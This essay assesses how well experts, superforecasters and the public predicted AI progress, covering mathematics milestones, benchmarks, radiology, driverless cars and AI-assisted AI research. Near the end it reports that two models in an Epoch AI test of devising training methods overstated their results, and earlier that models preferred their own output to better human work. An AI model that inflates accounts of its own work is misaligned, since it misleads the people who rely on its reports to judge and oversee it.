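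By 2021, OpenAI's Codex could write simple programs on request. In 2023, GPT-4 got the highest mark in an American history exam for school students. In November 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics exam, on which the best human entrant had scored 90.

The researchers did better on poker. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in about 3.6 years, and in July 2019 the program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker. They were too optimistic about laundry. They expected that in 5.6 years a robot would fold it as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee, but when Grace and colleagues asked again in late 2023, researchers still thought this was in the future.

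Researchers expected machines to fold shirts almost thirty years before they could compete with the best young mathematicians, but the mathematics came first. The superforecaster Dan Mayland mentions Moravec's paradox, a well-known warning that AI may excel at things people find hard and be surprisingly bad at things they find trivial. Rodney Brooks had accused outsiders of assuming that a machine that does something difficult can also do the easy things that go with it. The researchers seem to have made a related mistake by assuming that machines would master the easy things first.

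The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The typical AI specialist in it expected a machine to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030. The typical superforecaster expected this in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, solving five of the six problems. Both groups of forecasters also underestimated progress on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Knowing more about AI brought the specialists closer to the right date by making them expect faster progress. If Brooks were right about what technical knowledge teaches, the specialists should have given the later date.

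### The Millennium Prize question

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to do so. They gave their estimates between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

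The public and the superforecasters gave similar answers. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. The experts disagreed far more with each other than with the other groups. A quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November.

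The forecasts were low partly because of the rules for resolving the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute waited seven years after the Poincaré proof was published. Mayland therefore put the chance at only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Under these rules the Navier–Stokes proof cannot count before September 2028, so the low forecasts for 2027 will probably score well. If the institute accepts the proof by the end of 2030, Mayland's 40% will score 0.36 and the median expert's 20% will score 0.64, where lower is better.

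But the rules do not explain why so many panelists doubted that AI could do the mathematics. Murphy and colleagues quote a mathematician on the panel who wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative work "at all". Others thought it would take entirely new kinds of AI system. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to contribute anything serious. Panelists who gave high chances often relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Sceptics dismissed this as corporate talk. They had good reasons to discount a chief executive's promises, and Google DeepMind did not publish the solution, but Hassabis was much closer on the date than they were.

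The forecast from the 2023 survey was further off. Researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as these. After ChatGPT, their date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years earlier, but their dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

### Forecasts a few months or years ahead

People forecast AI better over short periods, though they still tended to guess too low. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts and members of the public to forecast AI's scores on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. In the summer of 2025, when the best score was 19%, the median expert expected 31% by the end of the year. The actual figure was 40.7%, and three quarters of the experts had forecast 37.5% or less. For 2030, the median forecast was 50% among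 the public and 75% among experts. 6% of the public expected AI to solve nearly all of the problems by then, compared with 23% of experts.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a harder tier of FrontierMath than the one the panel had been asked about, according to the technology site QbitAI. The public's forecast underestimated AI's performance on this benchmark by more than the experts' forecast did.

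Experts also underestimated AI's progress in programming. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader of that article pointed out, the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

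Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median respondent predicted 40% on FrontierMath, which was almost exactly right, and was fairly close on a test of software engineering. The larger errors were again underestimates. Respondents predicted 60% on a test of simple computer use, where the result was 72.6%, and their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low.

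The panel's newest forecast with a deadline, from spring 2026, is about the longest software task that a model will complete with 80% success by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR's measurement on 8 May had already passed the public's median of 3 hours. It was 18 minutes short of the experts' median and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. The answer can only rise, because the question is about the longest time any model reaches. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since May, so all three medians will probably prove too low. The differences between the groups are too small to show who understood the technology better.

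### Dates that came too early

The best evidence for the outsider claim is that in 2018 the American public forecast a 50% chance that machines would outperform the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2026. Machines still cannot do so, because many of those tasks are physical and AI also falls short on much office work.

Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better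 work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Epoch's standard is much higher than the one in the 2018 question. The median American would also fail to meet a specialist research group's standard, and might do worse than the models. The test alone therefore cannot rule out that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has arrived under the public's definition. It does show that a model can do extremely well on benchmarks and still fall short of a good employee.

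A 50% forecast for something that has not happened scores 0.25, where lower is better. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave their stricter version of HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, which scores 0.01. Practitioners have therefore done better so far on the general question. But most of their probability lies after 2026, so it is too soon to know whether their 50% date of 2061 will prove too late, as their dates for mathematics did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a consistent shift towards earlier estimates in expert surveys. If experts had been taking full account of the evidence, each revision would have been about as likely to move the date later as earlier. A run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that the original dates were too late.

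The AAAI Fellows polled in March 2016 were right too: none of them expected superintelligence within ten years, and it did not arrive.

Some practitioners made the same mistake as the public. In December 2024 Musk, by then the head of an AI company, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, so his forecast could still come true in 2027. Amodei also predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, which an expert on the panel called a "fantastic dud" in 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei was wrong about the date but largely right about what would happen there.

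In a well-known early forecast, Hinton said at a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

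### Brooks's scorecard

Unlike most critics of AI fears, Brooks has put dates on his views and checked them in public. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he has reviewed them every New Year's Day since. For each development, he gave the earliest year it could happen or the year by which it would happen, or wrote that it would not happen in his lifetime.

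In his January 2023 scorecard, a month after the release of ChatGPT, Brooks wrote that people had accused him of pessimism but he was starting to think he had been too optimistic. He expected overall progress to be even slower than he had thought five years before. A year later he counted as a success his prediction that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, deciding that it was large language models. The timing was good, but language models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge might have marked the prediction wrong.

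Brooks was too cautious about driverless taxis. He predicted that no driverless service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks has stressed that people still help the cars remotely, which is a fair objection to calling them "driverless".

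Brooks's scorecard is more honest than what most forecasters offer, but he both wrote the questions and judged the answers. Many of his predictions are that something will happen "not before" a certain year, so they count as correct for as long as nothing happens, which favours a cautious forecaster. Most also concern cars, robots and rockets, where companies must build physical machines and satisfy regulators. His record on these provides little evidence about software that proves theorems, the area in which AI researchers were most surprised.

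### Distance from the workplace

Hinton knew as much about neural networks as anyone, but he misjudged radiology because he didn't know enough about the job. In 2025, Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress about a study of three hospitals where radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to other doctors and supervising examinations. If software did all of the interpreting, a radiologist would still have 64% of the old workload per patient, and could handle 1/0.64, or about 1.6 times, as many patients. Hospitals would need just as many radiologists if the number of scans rose by the same factor.

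A second kind of distance separates practitioners, who are close to the technology, from most of the places where people will use it. One panelist quoted by Murphy and colleagues adapted an old saying to make this point: "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". Another wrote that a bottleneck becomes a bigger problem as everything around it speeds up, as the Suez Canal would if world shipping suddenly grew.

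The researchers' own forecasts show the effect. In 2016 they expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job in 10 to 13 years, a surgeon's in 31 to 46, and an AI researcher's in 80 to 124, depending on where the researchers had studied. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. Computing and mathematics received the most answers, with 91, ahead of the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. People in every job know how much of it outsiders don't see. Machines have since moved into programming and mathematics faster than into surgery or truck driving, so the researchers' ranking looks almost backwards.

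Forecasters from outside AI may judge the spread of a technology better than AI experts do, but it is too early to score the forecasts for driverless cars. The superforecasters' median forecast for driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips in 2030 was 8%, below the public's 12% and the experts' 20%. For 2027, Mayland forecast 2.2%, and the median expert forecast 7.3%. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies must go from city to city and deal with one set of regulations after another.

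Being close to a job can also mislead people. The mathematicians who thought AI was nowhere near a Millennium Prize Problem knew their work thoroughly. An important difference between mathematics and radiology is that a computer can check a proof, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, while a hospital has no such test for a conversation with a worried patient.

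Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan generalise from this difference in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. Epoch's work test fits their account, since the models that lead on benchmarks fell short when employees graded the models' research by hand. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, forecasts based on benchmarks will keep coming true early, while forecasts about whole occupations will keep running late.

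### Whether AI research is an exception

The main objection to this view is that AI may speed up its own development. Organisations outside the laboratories would then matter less, because the slow part would be making better models, and the models would do that work themselves. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence.

Some evidence for the speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying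 it could help other developers accelerate. The estimate is also for well-specified tasks, on which Kapoor and colleagues would expect rapid progress anyway.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is more of a problem for them because it tests judgment. It covers eight open-ended research tasks in which a model or a person chose the experiments and a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

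Epoch AI got the opposite result that month with a task closer to real invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* it asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Choosing the next experiment well is also open-ended, but it gives quick feedback, which having a new idea may not.

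AI research is the only workplace practitioners know firsthand, so their reports of a speed-up there deserve more weight than their forecasts about hospitals. In 2016, however, they predicted that it would take about a century for machines to do AI research.
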